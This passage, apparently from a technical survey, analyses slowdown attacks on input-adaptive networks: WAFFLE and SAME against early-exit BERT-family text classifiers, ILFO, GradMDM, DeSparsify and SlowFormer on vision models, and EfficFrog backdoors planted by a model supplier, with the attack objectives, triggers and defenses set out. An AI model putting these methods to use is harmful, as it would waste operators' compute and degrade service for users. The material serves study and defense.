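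### How much of the saving disappears

The table gives efficacy before and after the stronger version of WAFFLE. A dash means that Coalson and colleagues report no result.

| Task | What the model decides | DeeBERT | PABEE | PastFuture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.24 → 0.09 | 0.51 → 0.17 |
| MNLI | The same, with "contradicts" as an option | – | 0.28 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.05 |
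| MRPC | Are two news sentences paraphrases? | 0.35 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.15 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.31 → 0.06 | 0.50 → 0.07 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 0.36 → 0.22 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.52 → 0.25 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | – | 0.37 → 0.08 | – |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 0.34 → 0.13 | 0.32 → 0.08 | – |

In slides for the same work, Coalson and colleagues give the average loss of efficacy as 70%, which matches the table. A faster, gradient-based version of WAFFLE did less damage. On MRPC, for example, it left DeeBERT with an efficacy of 0.17, compared with 0.09 for the slower version.

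Early exits had saved these networks only a third to a half of their computation, so the attacks increase running time only modestly. Coalson and colleagues timed DeeBERT on five tasks and found that attacked texts took 21% to 38% longer than clean ones. If DeeBERT saves 35% of the computation, an attack that eliminates this saving makes each answer require about 1.5 times as much computation.

Chen and colleagues use different measures. Speedup is the number of layers in the model divided by the average number it computes, so a network with a speedup of 2 saves half the layers and one with a speedup of 1 saves nothing. The high-computation ratio is the share of texts that use at least 11 of 12 layers, or 22 of 24. It shows whether an attack delays most texts to the end or only moves many of them back a little. These are the results on SST-2 for SAME-Word, with exit thresholds that cost the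 models at most 2% of their performance:

| Model | Speedup | High-computation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT on BERT | 2.40 → 1.10 | 3% → 77% |
| DeeBERT on RoBERTa | 2.31 → 1.63 | 0.3% → 17% |
| PABEE on ALBERT | 2.67 → 1.26 | 0% → 53% |
| PABEE on BERT | 1.66 → 1.05 | 10% → 88% |

Across all the GLUE tasks and models, SAME removed about 80% of what Chen and colleagues call the efficiency gain. They calculate this gain from the speedup above 1, which makes the loss look somewhat larger than the loss of saved computation. In the first row, the speedup above 1 falls from 1.40 to 0.10, a loss of 93%, while the share of layers saved falls from 58% to 9%, a loss of 84%. Under a tighter limit on changed words, SAME-Word still removed 70% of DeeBERT's gain while changing no more than 3% of the words.

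Speedup also doesn't count the computation used by the internal classifiers, which the model runs on an attacked text without triggering an early exit. This is one reason the model could need more computation than the same model without exits, a possibility that Gu and colleagues mention in their survey of latency attacks.

### Which exit rules are weaker

Coalson and colleagues conclude that more complex exit mechanisms are more vulnerable, with PastFuture the weakest, PABEE next and DeeBERT the strongest. Chen and colleagues, who compared only DeeBERT and PABEE, found them equally vulnerable.

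The WAFFLE study's ranking of the three mechanisms depends on measuring the loss of efficacy in absolute terms. On the four tasks with results for all three, PastFuture lost 0.35 on average, while DeeBERT lost 0.22 and PABEE lost 0.21. But PastFuture also started higher, at about 0.5. As a share of the starting value, the losses were 69% for PastFuture, 68% for PABEE and 63% for DeeBERT. PastFuture still had the highest efficacy under attack, at 0.16 on average.

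DeeBERT also ran on BERT in those tests, while PABEE and PastFuture ran on ALBERT. Coalson and colleagues' transfer experiments used BERT for all three, and the order depended on the task. PastFuture lost the largest share on RTE (77%, against 66% for DeeBERT and 64% for PABEE), and PABEE lost the largest share on QQP (54%, against 48% for PastFuture and 44% for DeeBERT). These results are too inconsistent to support a general rule about complexity.

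In the SAME results, the choice of underlying model mattered more than the exit rule. At the stricter threshold setting, the attack removed 75% of the gain from DeeBERT models and 85% from PABEE models. This gap is not good evidence that patience is the weaker rule, because the DeeBERT figure includes versions built on RoBERTa, which were much more resistant. When both rules ran on BERT, SAME-Word removed 90% of DeeBERT's gain and 86% of PABEE's. Chen and colleagues attribute RoBERTa's resistance to its longer training on more text.

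Patience had a reputation for resisting attacks because Zhou and colleagues found that it protected accuracy against TextFooler. As late as 2025, *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* listed this as an advantage because several classifiers contribute to each prediction. SAME removed that advantage on film reviews. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 64.2% with the patience rule and from 89.9% to 63.5% with the entropy rule, although the attack was not designed to cause errors. When Chen and colleagues also rewarded wrong answers, accuracy fell to 20.1% and 24.1%, and the slowdown stayed the same. Most attacked texts reach the last layer, where one classifier decides alone, instead of exiting early when several classifiers agree.

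### Ordinary text attacks cause delays too

Both teams report that attacks designed to cause errors do little to slow a model, as Hong and colleagues found for images, but their own results are more mixed. TextFooler cut PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19 on QNLI and to 0.24 on MNLI. Coalson and colleagues attribute these drops to PastFuture's sensitivity to input changes, but TextFooler also cut DeeBERT's efficacy from 0.34 to 0.20 on CoLA.

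In the SAME study, TextFooler lowered DeeBERT's speedup on SST-2 from 2.40 to 1.83, removing 41% of the gain from early exit. TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with synonyms, lowered PABEE's speedup on MRPC from 1.66 to 1.25, removing more than 60% of its gain. In other cases, the same kind of attack made models faster. HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose word swaps, raised the speedup of the RoBERTa version of DeeBERT on QQP from 2.09 to 6.48, so the average text exited before the end of the second layer.

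Attacks designed to cause delays still slow the classifier much more than attacks designed to cause errors. But the contrast is weaker for text than for images. This is probably because PGD and TextFooler stop searching at different points, though neither team tested this explanation. PGD keeps altering an image after the network has misclassified it, which produces a confident error. TextFooler stops at the first edit that changes the answer, so many of its texts may be near the boundary between two labels, where confidence is low.

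### What the slowed texts have in common

Coalson and colleagues examined the 100 QQP texts that slowed DeeBERT the most and found that 84% contained a subject that did not match its verb and 31% contained a changed name. WAFFLE often removed verbs or turned nouns into verbs, as when "a cut-and-paste job" became "a cut-and-paste worked". Such sentences are rare in BERT's training text, and Coalson and colleagues suggest that this makes the model less certain.

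The counts are weak evidence for that explanation because they cover only the most successful texts. Coalson and colleagues also found the same two features in texts from ordinary attacks, which they say caused almost no slowdown. Broken grammar may therefore be a common by-product of replacing words automatically. Coalson and colleagues think the slowdown differs because ordinary attacks raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer, while WAFFLE lowers its confidence in every answer.

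In an example from Chen and colleagues, a reviewer writes that a film may seem bare "but it goes deeper than that", and SAME misspells "but" as "bujt" without changing the grammar. A person still reads the sentence correctly, but the model loses the word that marks the turn from criticism to praise. Chen and colleagues suggest that its early layers can't detect the contrast without that word. TextBugger misspells "deeper" instead and leaves "but" unchanged.

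The studies' results also seem to conflict on whether more edits cause more delay. In 100 random texts from each of two tasks, Coalson and colleagues found no link between the share of words that WAFFLE changed and the number of layers it added. Chen and colleagues found that raising the limit on changed words from 3% to 10% increased DeeBERT's loss from 70% to 90% of its gain. WAFFLE stops editing once a text reaches the target score, which could explain the difference. Easy texts get few edits and resistant ones get many, and this could hide any benefit of further edits. Chen and colleagues attacked the same tasks under different limits, which is a better test of what extra edits do.

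Efficacy and speedup record only where a text exits, so they don't show how confidence changes from layer to layer. An attacked text might get low confidence at every classifier, which WAFFLE's score rewards. Its confidence might also oscillate, with different labels ahead at successive layers, which SAME's disagreement objective encourages. Oscillation between labels is enough to defeat a patience rule. A confidence rule would still stop at any peak above its threshold, so the attacker would also have to keep the peaks below it.

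### Attackers who cannot see inside the model

Coalson and colleagues describe the TextFooler version of WAFFLE as a black-box attack because it needs no gradients. However, its score uses the output of every internal classifier. A service would normally return only one prediction, so an outsider would need another way to get those outputs.

An attacker can craft the texts on a substitute model. When the substitute and the victim were separately trained BERT models with PastFuture exits, the victim's efficacy fell from 0.50 to 0.25 on RTE and from 0.51 to 0.33 on QQP, about half the effect of a direct attack. Texts crafted on PABEE also slowed PastFuture when both used BERT, lowering its efficacy on RTE from 0.50 to 0.29. Texts crafted on DeeBERT lowered it only to 0.40.

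Changing the underlying model weakened the transfer. Texts crafted on a BERT version of PABEE lowered the efficacy of an ALBERT version only from 0.22 to 0.21 on RTE, but from 0.28 to 0.16 on MNLI. In the SAME study, transferred texts removed 10% to 55% of DeeBERT's gain and 12% to 39% of PABEE's, depending on the substitute, the task and the type of edit. As with images, an attacker without access to the model usually leaves much of the saving in place.

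A cruder method puts the same word at the start of every text. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words from BERT's vocabulary on a tenth of the SST-2 test set and kept "unable", the one that caused the most delay. Adding it to every review lowered efficacy by 9% and accuracy by 14%. Repeating it three times lowered efficacy by 18% and accuracy by only 3%. An attacker could use this trigger without further calculation, but it saves little effort if the goal is a large slowdown, and a filter could easily remove it.

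Zhang and colleagues' attack estimates the exit layer from the response time, since later exits take longer, so it needs neither a substitute model nor the internal outputs. It first groups the response times of many ordinary queries to learn how many exits the model has, then matches each new response to a group. This identified the exit correctly more than 85% of the time. On SST-2, with an ALBERT model and a confidence threshold of 0.9, the attack moved the average exit from layer 1.89 to 8.76, compared with 8.97 for an attacker with full access. That is more than four times the original computation, a larger increase than in the WAFFLE tests because this model had been exiting so early. Most attacks took fewer than 100 queries per text. The experiments ran on a single server, so the timings probably contained little of the noise of a real connection.

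### Training on attacked texts

Adversarial training failed as a defense in the WAFFLE study. Coalson and colleagues retrained PABEE on two tasks with attacked texts making up 20% of each batch. The retrained models almost stopped exiting early, with an efficacy of only 0.04 on clean text, so WAFFLE could not slow them further. TextFooler still reduced one retrained model's accuracy on RTE from 81% to 8%.

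To make the models exit earlier, Coalson and colleagues lowered the number of classifiers that had to agree from seven to three. Efficacy on clean text stayed between 0.05 and 0.13 in three of the four cases. In the fourth it rose to 0.65, but accuracy was 53% on a task with two possible answers, and neither attack changed the efficacy or the accuracy. A model that gave every text the same answer would produce the same pattern.

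Chen and colleagues partly defended against SAME by training on equal numbers of clean and attacked texts, then resetting the exit threshold so that each retrained model was as fast on clean text as the original. Across two tasks and two models, the average speedup on clean text was 2.25. SAME reduced it to about 1.2 without the defense and to 1.58 after training on TextFooler texts. Training on SAME's own texts gave an average of 1.78, but this was raised by a PABEE model on MRPC, which kept a speedup of 3.20 out of 3.45. Training on TextFooler texts worked slightly better in the other three cases.

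Resetting the threshold may explain much of the disagreement between the studies, since the old exit rule can be too strict for a retrained model. But a looser rule may reduce accuracy, and Chen and colleagues report only speed when they compare the retrained models.

### Cleaning the text with a chat model

Many of the texts that slowed the classifier contained bad grammar, so Coalson and colleagues tried correcting them before classification. They gave ChatGPT 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks, asked "Can you fix all of these?", and passed the results to PastFuture.

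| Task | Average exit layer, attacked | After cleaning | Accuracy, attacked | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 11.5 | 7.5 | 54% | 66% |
| QQP | 9.6 | 7.1 | 56% | 80% |

This restored most of the speed, since PastFuture normally exits after about six of its 12 layers. Accuracy recovered less, especially on MNLI, where PastFuture gets 86% of the full clean test set right. With 50 texts per task, the gain on MNLI was six more correct answers. Grammarly, a grammar checker, left the exit layer almost unchanged on both tasks, so the chat model probably did more than correct grammar. It may have predicted the original wording from context.

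Cleaning can also damage benign inputs. On CoLA, where the model must decide whether a sentence is grammatical, a cleaner that corrects grammar would remove the errors the model is supposed to detect. Coalson and colleagues did not test the method on CoLA or against an attacker who chooses edits that survive the cleaning.

The larger problem is the compute that cleaning requires. Cleaning spared the classifier four layers per text on MNLI and 2.5 on QQP, but the operator doesn't know in advance which texts are attacked, so would have to clean all of them. If every text were attacked, a cleaner for MNLI would save compute overall only if it used less per text than four layers of the classifier. If one text in ten were attacked, it would have to use less than 0.4 of a layer.

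A chat model takes far more computation than that. Coalson and colleagues suggest that an operator could run one in-house, such as Vicuna-13B, which has 13 billion weights to BERT's 110 million. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, and the chat model has to both read the text and rewrite it. By this estimate, cleaning a text takes more than 200 times as much computation as running it through every layer of BERT. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that their defenses take longer than the undefended classifier and describe the experiment as exploratory. An operator worried only about slowdown would do better to switch off the early exits and run all 12 layers for every text.

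## Slowing networks that skip layers or drop tokens

DeepSloth and WAFFLE slow a network by making its internal classifiers uncertain. Other input-adaptive networks have no internal classifiers and always produce their output from the last layer. They save computation by skipping some layers or by dropping the parts of an image that they score as unimportant. Attackers can slow these networks too, because what they skip or drop also depends on the input.

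### How a gate skips a layer

SkipNet, the image classifier that DeepSloth's altered pictures also slowed, has a gate at each block of layers. If xₗ is the input to block l and Fₗ(xₗ) is the block's result, the next block receives

xₗ₊₁ = gₗ · Fₗ(xₗ) + (1 − gₗ) · xₗ

A small gating network computes a value Gₗ between 0 and 1 from the input. If Gₗ is at least 0.5, gₗ is 1 and the block runs. Otherwise gₗ is 0, the block is skipped, and its input passes on unchanged.

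The same idea works on a smaller scale. ManiDP puts gates on channels, the parallel units inside a layer, so the network can run only part of a layer. SACT adds up a "halting score" from block to block and stops running a group of blocks once the total is high enough.

### ILFO: gate values as a stand-in for energy

To raise a network's energy use, Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020), in *ILFO*, used the network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for energy, because an attacker has no formula that gives energy use from the pixels. In SkipNet, these outputs are the gate values, which change smoothly with the pixels and show how close each skipped block is to running. The gates' final decisions are less useful to an attacker because a jump from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. The researchers knew of no earlier attack on the energy consumption of an input-adaptive network.

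Pan, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *GradMDM*, restate the objective in a simple form. The attacker looks for the change to the image that minimizes

γ × (squared size of the change) − [min(G₁, τ) + min(G₂, τ) + … + min(G_N, τ)]

where τ is the gate threshold and γ sets how much a visible change counts against the attack. (ILFO itself gives each gate its own preset threshold.) Suppose three gates have values of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7, with a threshold of 0.5. The bracket adds up to 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.5 = 1.15, and it can't exceed 1.5. Raising the third gate further gains nothing, so the search works on the two that are still shut. DeepSloth sets a fixed limit on each color value, whereas ILFO makes the attacker pay for every bit of change, which, as *Energy-Latency Attacks* explains, keeps the altered image close to the original.

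ILFO restored up to 100% of the FLOPs that the networks had saved. On SkipNet, it restored an average of 84% for CIFAR-10 and 81% for ImageNet.

### What a percentage is a percentage of

A recovery of 100% means that the attacked network does as much work as it would with nothing skipped. It doesn't mean that the work has doubled. Two measures are in use, and they divide the same extra work by different things:

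recovery = (attacked − normal) / (full − normal)

increase over normal cost = (attacked − normal) / normal

"Normal" is the computation the adaptive network uses on clean inputs, and "full" is the computation used by the static network, which skips nothing. Full recovery doubles computation if the network normally skips half of its work, but adds only 25% if it skips a fifth. Recovery measures how completely the attack defeats the skipping mechanism, while the increase over normal computation is what would be reflected in the operator's bill.

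Large reported figures usually come from the second measure. Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2022), in *EREBA*, report that a black-box attack can increase energy consumption by 2,000%, to 21 times what the original inputs use. Restoring skipped work could do that only in a network that normally uses less than 5% of its full energy, so this is probably an extreme case. Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more moderate example in slides for *SoK*, their overview of such attacks, where the number of successful inferences on a Galaxy S9+ phone fell from about 10,000 to as few as 3,576. If the total energy was fixed, each inference would use nearly three times as much.

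### Why some gates stay shut: GradAuto and GradMDM

ILFO follows the gradient of its objective directly, which leaves some of the network's computational savings intact. In *GradAuto*, Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tracked the gate values during an attack and found two reasons for this.

One problem is that the gradient's size is erratic. It stays small for most of the search and jumps whenever a gate opens, because a whole block of layers joins the calculation. Gates also usually end in a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at the ends. Its slope is 0.25 at an input of 0 but only 0.0066 at an input of −5, so a firmly shut gate gives a signal about 38 times weaker than one halfway between open and shut. GradAuto keeps the search stable by limiting how fast the objective can change from step to step.

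The other reason is that a step that opens one gate can close another that the attacker had already opened. Suppose an image has two pixels, and opening a shut gate requires lowering pixel 1 by one unit and raising pixel 2 by two. If an open gate depends on pixel 1 staying high, the step would close it. GradAuto removes the conflicting part of the step and keeps the rest, so the attacker only raises pixel 2.

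GradMDM keeps this correction and adds a way to choose which gates to open, because a small enough change to the image can't open them all. Suppose two shut gates have values of 0.40 and 0.20, and the attacker can raise them by 0.12 in total. ILFO's objective pushes both equally, to 0.46 and 0.26, and neither opens. GradMDM raises each gate value in the objective to the fourth power, which makes the push proportional to the cube of the value. The gate at 0.40 then gets eight times the push of the other and reaches about 0.51, which opens it.

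The table gives average recovery, so the baseline is the full computation of the static network. SkipNet+HRL is a version of SkipNet whose gates learned to skip layers more efficiently through reinforcement learning.

| Network | Dataset | ILFO | GradMDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet | ImageNet | 81.4% | 99.3% |
| SkipNet | CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| SACT | ImageNet | 91.1% | 99.0% |
| SACT | CIFAR-10 | 72.5% | 99.0% |
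| ManiDP | ImageNet | 85.6% | 99.3% |
| ManiDP | CIFAR-10 | 80.3% | 99.0% |
| SkipNet+HRL | ImageNet | 49.6% | 73.4% |
| SkipNet+HRL | CIFAR-10 | 5.2% | 30.0% |

The last two rows matter most for a defender because they show that how a gate learns can protect much of the saving. On SkipNet+HRL with ImageNet, the correction for conflicts alone raised recovery to 54.0%, and the fourth power alone raised it to 69.0%, so most of GradMDM's gain comes from choosing the right gates. Smaller differences are less reliable, since two tables in the paper give 54.0% and 50.7% for what appears to be the same setting. The GradMDM tables don't include GradAuto, which has a claimed average recovery of 100%, so it is unclear whether GradMDM, the later attack, is stronger.

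GradMDM changes images very little. On SkipNet with ImageNet, it typically changed a color value by about 0.3 levels on a 256-level scale, compared with 0.5 for ILFO and a maximum of about 8 for DeepSloth. The attack reduced SkipNet's accuracy from 77.5% to 36.2%, but adding a term for the correct class to the attack's loss brought accuracy back to 77.5% while restoring just as much of the skipped computation.

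### How a vision transformer drops tokens

A vision transformer splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 tokens, one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels, and adds a class token that collects information for the final answer. Attention compares every token with every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens. Dropping tokens that show empty background therefore saves a lot of computation. Researchers have mainly attacked three methods of dropping tokens.

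At each block, A-ViT computes a halting score for each token from one of the numbers that represent the token. It adds up each token's scores across blocks and, when the total gets close to 1, drops the token from the remaining blocks.

In each block of AdaViT, a small decision network chooses whether to use each token, attention head and part of the block.

ATS scores each token mainly by how strongly the class token attends to it, then scales the scores to add up to 1. It lays the scores end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1, marks evenly spaced points on the line, and keeps each token whose segment contains at least one point. Suppose four tokens score 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The first three points fall in the first token's segment and the last falls in the third's, so ATS keeps two tokens. If every token scored 0.25, each point would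 fall in a different segment and ATS would keep all four.

### DeSparsify: a separate change for each image

*DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate objective for each method. The attacker pushes A-ViT's halting totals towards 0, pushes every AdaViT decision towards "keep", and makes ATS's scores uniform. The ATS objective applies DeepSloth's idea to attention scores instead of class probabilities. A further term keeps the class probabilities close to the original ones. Each color value may change by up to 16 levels, twice DeepSloth's limit.

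On a small transformer called DeiT-S, the attack undid 74% of the computational saving from ATS, 44% from AdaViT and 100% from A-ViT. Accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. The paper reports that the attack on ATS increases FLOPs by 74%, memory use by 37% and energy by 72%. The memory and energy figures are increases over normal levels, but the 74% is the share of the saving that the attack undid. FLOPs rose by only 36% over their normal level.

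Changing the baseline reverses the ranking of the three methods. A-ViT loses all of its compute savings, but it had saved the least, so its compute rises by only 29%. AdaViT keeps more than half of its savings, yet its compute rises by 45%, the most of the three.

Yehezkel and colleagues suggest that A-ViT is so vulnerable to the attack because its decision depends on a single number. AdaViT resisted the attack partly because it used no tokens in three of its twelve blocks, even on clean images, and the attack could not change that.

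Easy images were easier to slow than hard ones. Under ATS, images that normally took 2.7 billion FLOPs took 4.2 billion when attacked, while images that normally took 3.3 billion took only 3.9 billion. The hard images had less saved computation to lose, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because they also ended up using fewer FLOPs than the easy ones.

The measurements on a graphics processor complicate the picture. AdaViT and A-ViT, as implemented, only set the dropped tokens to zero and carry out the same operations on them, so neither the saving nor its loss appears on real hardware. ATS does remove tokens:

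| DeiT-S | Energy per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| No token dropping | 3,020 mJ | 10.9 ms |
| ATS, clean images | 2,663 mJ | 12.8 ms |
| ATS, attacked images | 4,595 mJ | 13.8 ms |

ATS used 12% less energy than the static network on clean images but was slower, because choosing tokens takes time. Under attack it used 52% more energy than the static network, although it still performed fewer FLOPs. An attack can therefore push the network's energy use above the static network's, even though it cannot do the same to its FLOPs. These results cover one method on one type of processor, and other hardware may give a better result.

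### SlowFormer: one patch for every image

To alter individual pixels on a robot or a drone, an attacker would usually have to intercept the image between the camera and the processor. *SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a patch that the attacker calculates once and can paste on any image. The patch measures 64 by 64 pixels, or 8% of the picture, and can contain any colors. The attack's objectives are close to DeSparsify's, but in the main tests it doesn't try to preserve the model's answer.

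The table compares the two attacks with both baselines. Costs are in billions of FLOPs.

| Attack | Model | Normal | Attacked | Full | Recovery | Increase over normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSparsify | ATS, small | 3.09 | 4.20 | 4.6 | 74% | 36% |
| SlowFormer | ATS, small | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 60% | 29% |
| DeSparsify | AdaViT, small | 2.25 | 3.27 | 4.6 | 44% | 45% |
| SlowFormer | AdaViT, small | 2.25 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 40% | 42% |
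| DeSparsify | A-ViT, small | 3.57 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 100% | 29% |
| SlowFormer | A-ViT, small | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 99% | 24% |
| SlowFormer | A-ViT, tiny | 0.87 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 100% | 45% |
| SlowFormer | A-ViT, tiny, on CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 41% | about 430% |

The last row uses CIFAR-10, and the others use ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, A-ViT normally drops most tokens by the second layer and does less than a tenth of the full computation. The patch undoes only 41% of that saving, but each image then takes more than five times as much computation as before.

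*A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) also compares the two attacks and suggests that separate changes do slightly better because they adapt to each image. The comparison is rough because the two teams applied ATS to different layers. Yehezkel and colleagues also tried a patch of the same size, which recovered 40% from ATS, compared with 60% for SlowFormer's. This 20-point gap between the two patches is larger than the gap between SlowFormer's patch and DeSparsify's separate changes.

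The patch is much easier to notice because it is visible in the corner of the picture and cut the small models' accuracy from 77–79% to 2.3% or less. When Navaneet and colleagues added a loss term to preserve the answer, the tiny A-ViT's accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 68.5%, and the patch still undid 92% of the computational saving. They tested this only on A-ViT, the weakest of the three methods.

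Even a small patch can slow these networks. A patch covering 2% of the image restored 90% of the computation that the tiny A-ViT had saved, and one covering a single token restored 27%, probably because attention lets a few altered tokens change the scores across the whole image. Covering the entire image raised AdaViT's computation to 4.18 billion FLOPs, well above the 3.27 billion that DeSparsify reached. The identical normal computation in both studies suggests that they used the same AdaViT model. If so, the blocks that stayed idle in DeSparsify's tests can run, but a faint change to a photograph isn't enough to activate them.

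Patches designed only to cause errors reduced computation instead. One cut the tiny ATS model's computation from 0.84 to 0.61 billion FLOPs. Such a patch probably draws most of the attention to itself, leaving the other tokens with low scores, so ATS drops more of them. In DeepSloth's tests, ordinary attacks also mostly made images exit sooner.

SlowFormer's tests don't fully support its claim to be practical. Navaneet and colleagues pasted the patch digitally at a known position and counted FLOPs without measuring power. A printed patch would look different in size, angle and lighting as the camera moved.

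### Defenses that clean, retrain or cap

GradMDM restored 73.4% of the computation that an undefended network had saved. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, lowered this to 43.8%, and spatial smoothing, which blurs neighboring pixels together, lowered it to 49.0%. Adversarial training lowered it the most, to 39.2%. Rathnasuriya and colleagues found that JPEG compression helped much less against DeepSloth on a multi-exit ResNet-56, where it raised efficacy from 0.01 to only 0.08. Smoothing raised it to 0.33, compared with 0.54 on clean images. GradMDM's changes to an image are much fainter than DeepSloth's, which may be why compression removes more of them.

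Adversarial training also helped against SlowFormer. When Navaneet and colleagues trained A-ViT on images with a growing collection of patches, recovery fell from 100% to 34%.

Yehezkel and colleagues limited the number of tokens in each block to the average on held-out clean images. Under attack, ATS then used 3.17 billion FLOPs, close to the normal 3.09 billion, and they report no loss of accuracy on clean images. The cap works however the attacker changes the scores, because it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack. But it doesn't control which tokens are kept, so an attacker could try to make the network keep useless tokens and cause errors instead of slowing it down.

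### One weakness, and a different one in expert routing

GradMDM is good evidence that these mechanisms share a weakness. The same method undid 98.0% of the saving from an early-exit network of the kind that Kaya and colleagues built, 95.0% from A-ViT, and about 99% from networks that skip layers or channels. In their survey of latency attacks, Gu and colleagues call the common pattern "intermediate-work amplification", meaning that some stage inside the network receives more work than an ordinary input would give it. Rathnasuriya and colleagues define the attacker's problem in a way that fits all of these networks, as finding the allowed change to the input that maximizes resource use on a given network and given hardware. Including the hardware is sensible, given what happened to the energy use of ATS.

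An altered image that slows one network may not slow another, even if both share the same weakness. Changes that GradMDM made for SkipNet undid 93.7% of the computational saving in ManiDP, which skips channels, but only 42.5% in SkipNet+HRL, which is more similar to SkipNet. DeSparsify's changes mostly failed when the victim dropped tokens by a different method, unless the attacker had calculated them on all three methods together.

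Both overviews also mention mixture-of-experts models, which Rathnasuriya and colleagues list as a target for future attacks. In these models a layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The number of experts per token is usually fixed, so a hostile input can change which experts do the work but not the amount of work per token. Suppose eight experts run on eight processors, one on each, and a batch creates 800 expert assignments. If the assignments are spread evenly, each processor handles 100. If an attacker's text steers them all to two experts, two processors handle 400 each and the other six are idle. The layer then takes about four times as long because it must wait for the busiest processors. The FLOPs don't change, so recovery and the increase over normal FLOPs would both be zero. A cap on total work would not prevent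 the slowdown. The operator would need a limit for each expert and a rule for whether the excess tokens wait, go to another expert or skip the layer.

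## Attacks by the supplier of the model: planted slowness and revealing exit times

The attacks described so far alter the inputs of a network that its owner trained honestly. But many organisations download a network, pay another company to train one, or rent one from a cloud provider along with the machines that run it. Whoever trains the network influences how confident each internal classifier is on each kind of input, and therefore where inputs exit.

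A dishonest supplier can make a network slow, either on every input or only on inputs that contain a secret mark. The supplier can also arrange the exits so that the time an answer takes reveals something private about the input.

### A trigger that keeps the network running

The backdoor that Kaya and colleagues examined changed the network's answer, and exiting early partly protected against it. *The Dark Side of Dynamic Routing Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023, a separate paper from the one that introduced SAME) described a backdoor called EfficFrog that delays the exit. A network with this backdoor exits normally on images without the trigger but keeps computing when the trigger is present.

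The attacker starts with a clean network and searches for the trigger while the weights stay fixed. The trigger is a single faint pattern, confined to a small square of the image, that pushes the internal classifiers towards a uniform output. This is DeepSloth's goal, but here the attacker can also change the network to suit the pattern. The attacker retrains it with

total loss = λ₁ × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) + λ₂ × (d₁D₁ + d₂D₂ + … + d_N₋₁D_N₋₁)

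Lᵢ is the usual loss of classifier i on clean images, which keeps ordinary answers correct and confident. Dᵢ is the distance between that classifier's output on an image with the trigger and a uniform output. The weight dᵢ is the share of the network remaining after exit i. In the cat network, whose exits come after 0.3, 0.6 and 1 of the full computation, d₁ would be 0.7 and d₂ would be 0.4. Early exits get more weight because an image that leaves at the first exit never reaches the others.

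Chen and colleagues tested VGG-19, MobileNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They put the trigger on 5, 10 or 15% of the training images, trained the internal classifiers in two ways and tried 16 confidence thresholds from 0.2 to 0.95. The table shows the results on test images with the trigger, for models trained with the trigger on 10% of images. It compares the attack with BadNets, an ordinary backdoor that causes wrong answers.

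| Dataset | Network | Blocks run, BadNets | Blocks run, EfficFrog | Efficacy, BadNets | Efficacy, EfficFrog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 1.02 | 3.92 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet | 1.01 | 3.51 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 1.04 | 4.39 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19 | 1.09 | 4.12 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Tiny ImageNet | MobileNet | 1.04 | 3.56 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
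| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-56 | 1.06 | 4.21 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

BadNets produces confident errors, so nearly all its images leave at the first exit, just as images altered with PGD left early in the DeepSloth tests. Clean images normally exit later than confidently misclassified ones, so EfficFrog's increase over normal computation is probably smaller than the table's comparison with BadNets suggests.

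EfficFrog also leaves networks with much higher efficacy than DeepSloth did when it changed each image separately. The thresholds may explain part of this difference. The backdoored networks' confidence on images with the trigger was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, so they would still exit early at the loosest thresholds. If the published figures average over all 16 thresholds, they understate the damage at a typical threshold such as 0.9. Poisoning more images also affected the two measures differently. When the share rose from 5% to 15%, the number of blocks VGG-19 ran on CIFAR-10 rose from 3.42 to 4.10, but its efficacy hardly changed.

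Most of the slowdown comes from the retraining. When 5% of the training images carried a trigger that the attacker had not optimised, VGG-19 still ran 3.12 blocks on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.42 for the optimised trigger. This helps explain why a single pattern can work on every image in this attack, while DeepSloth's universal perturbation, which had to suit a fixed network, left most exits in use.

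Chen and colleagues checked whether a buyer would notice the backdoor by plotting accuracy against computation at different thresholds and measuring the distance between the backdoored network's curve and a clean network's. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of images poisoned, the distance was 0.18 on clean images and 1.58 on images with the trigger. They also report that two existing defences against ordinary backdoors failed to stop the attack.

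The attacker has to control both the training and some of the later inputs, but can then slow the network with any image, without calculating anything new for that image.

### Sponge poisoning: fewer zeros to skip

Early exits skip whole layers, but some specialised chips also skip work within a layer. Many image networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so a chip can skip it. The more zeros a network produces (its activation sparsity), the more work the chip saves. One early design, Cnvlutin, halved energy use and processed 1.37 times as many images in the same time.

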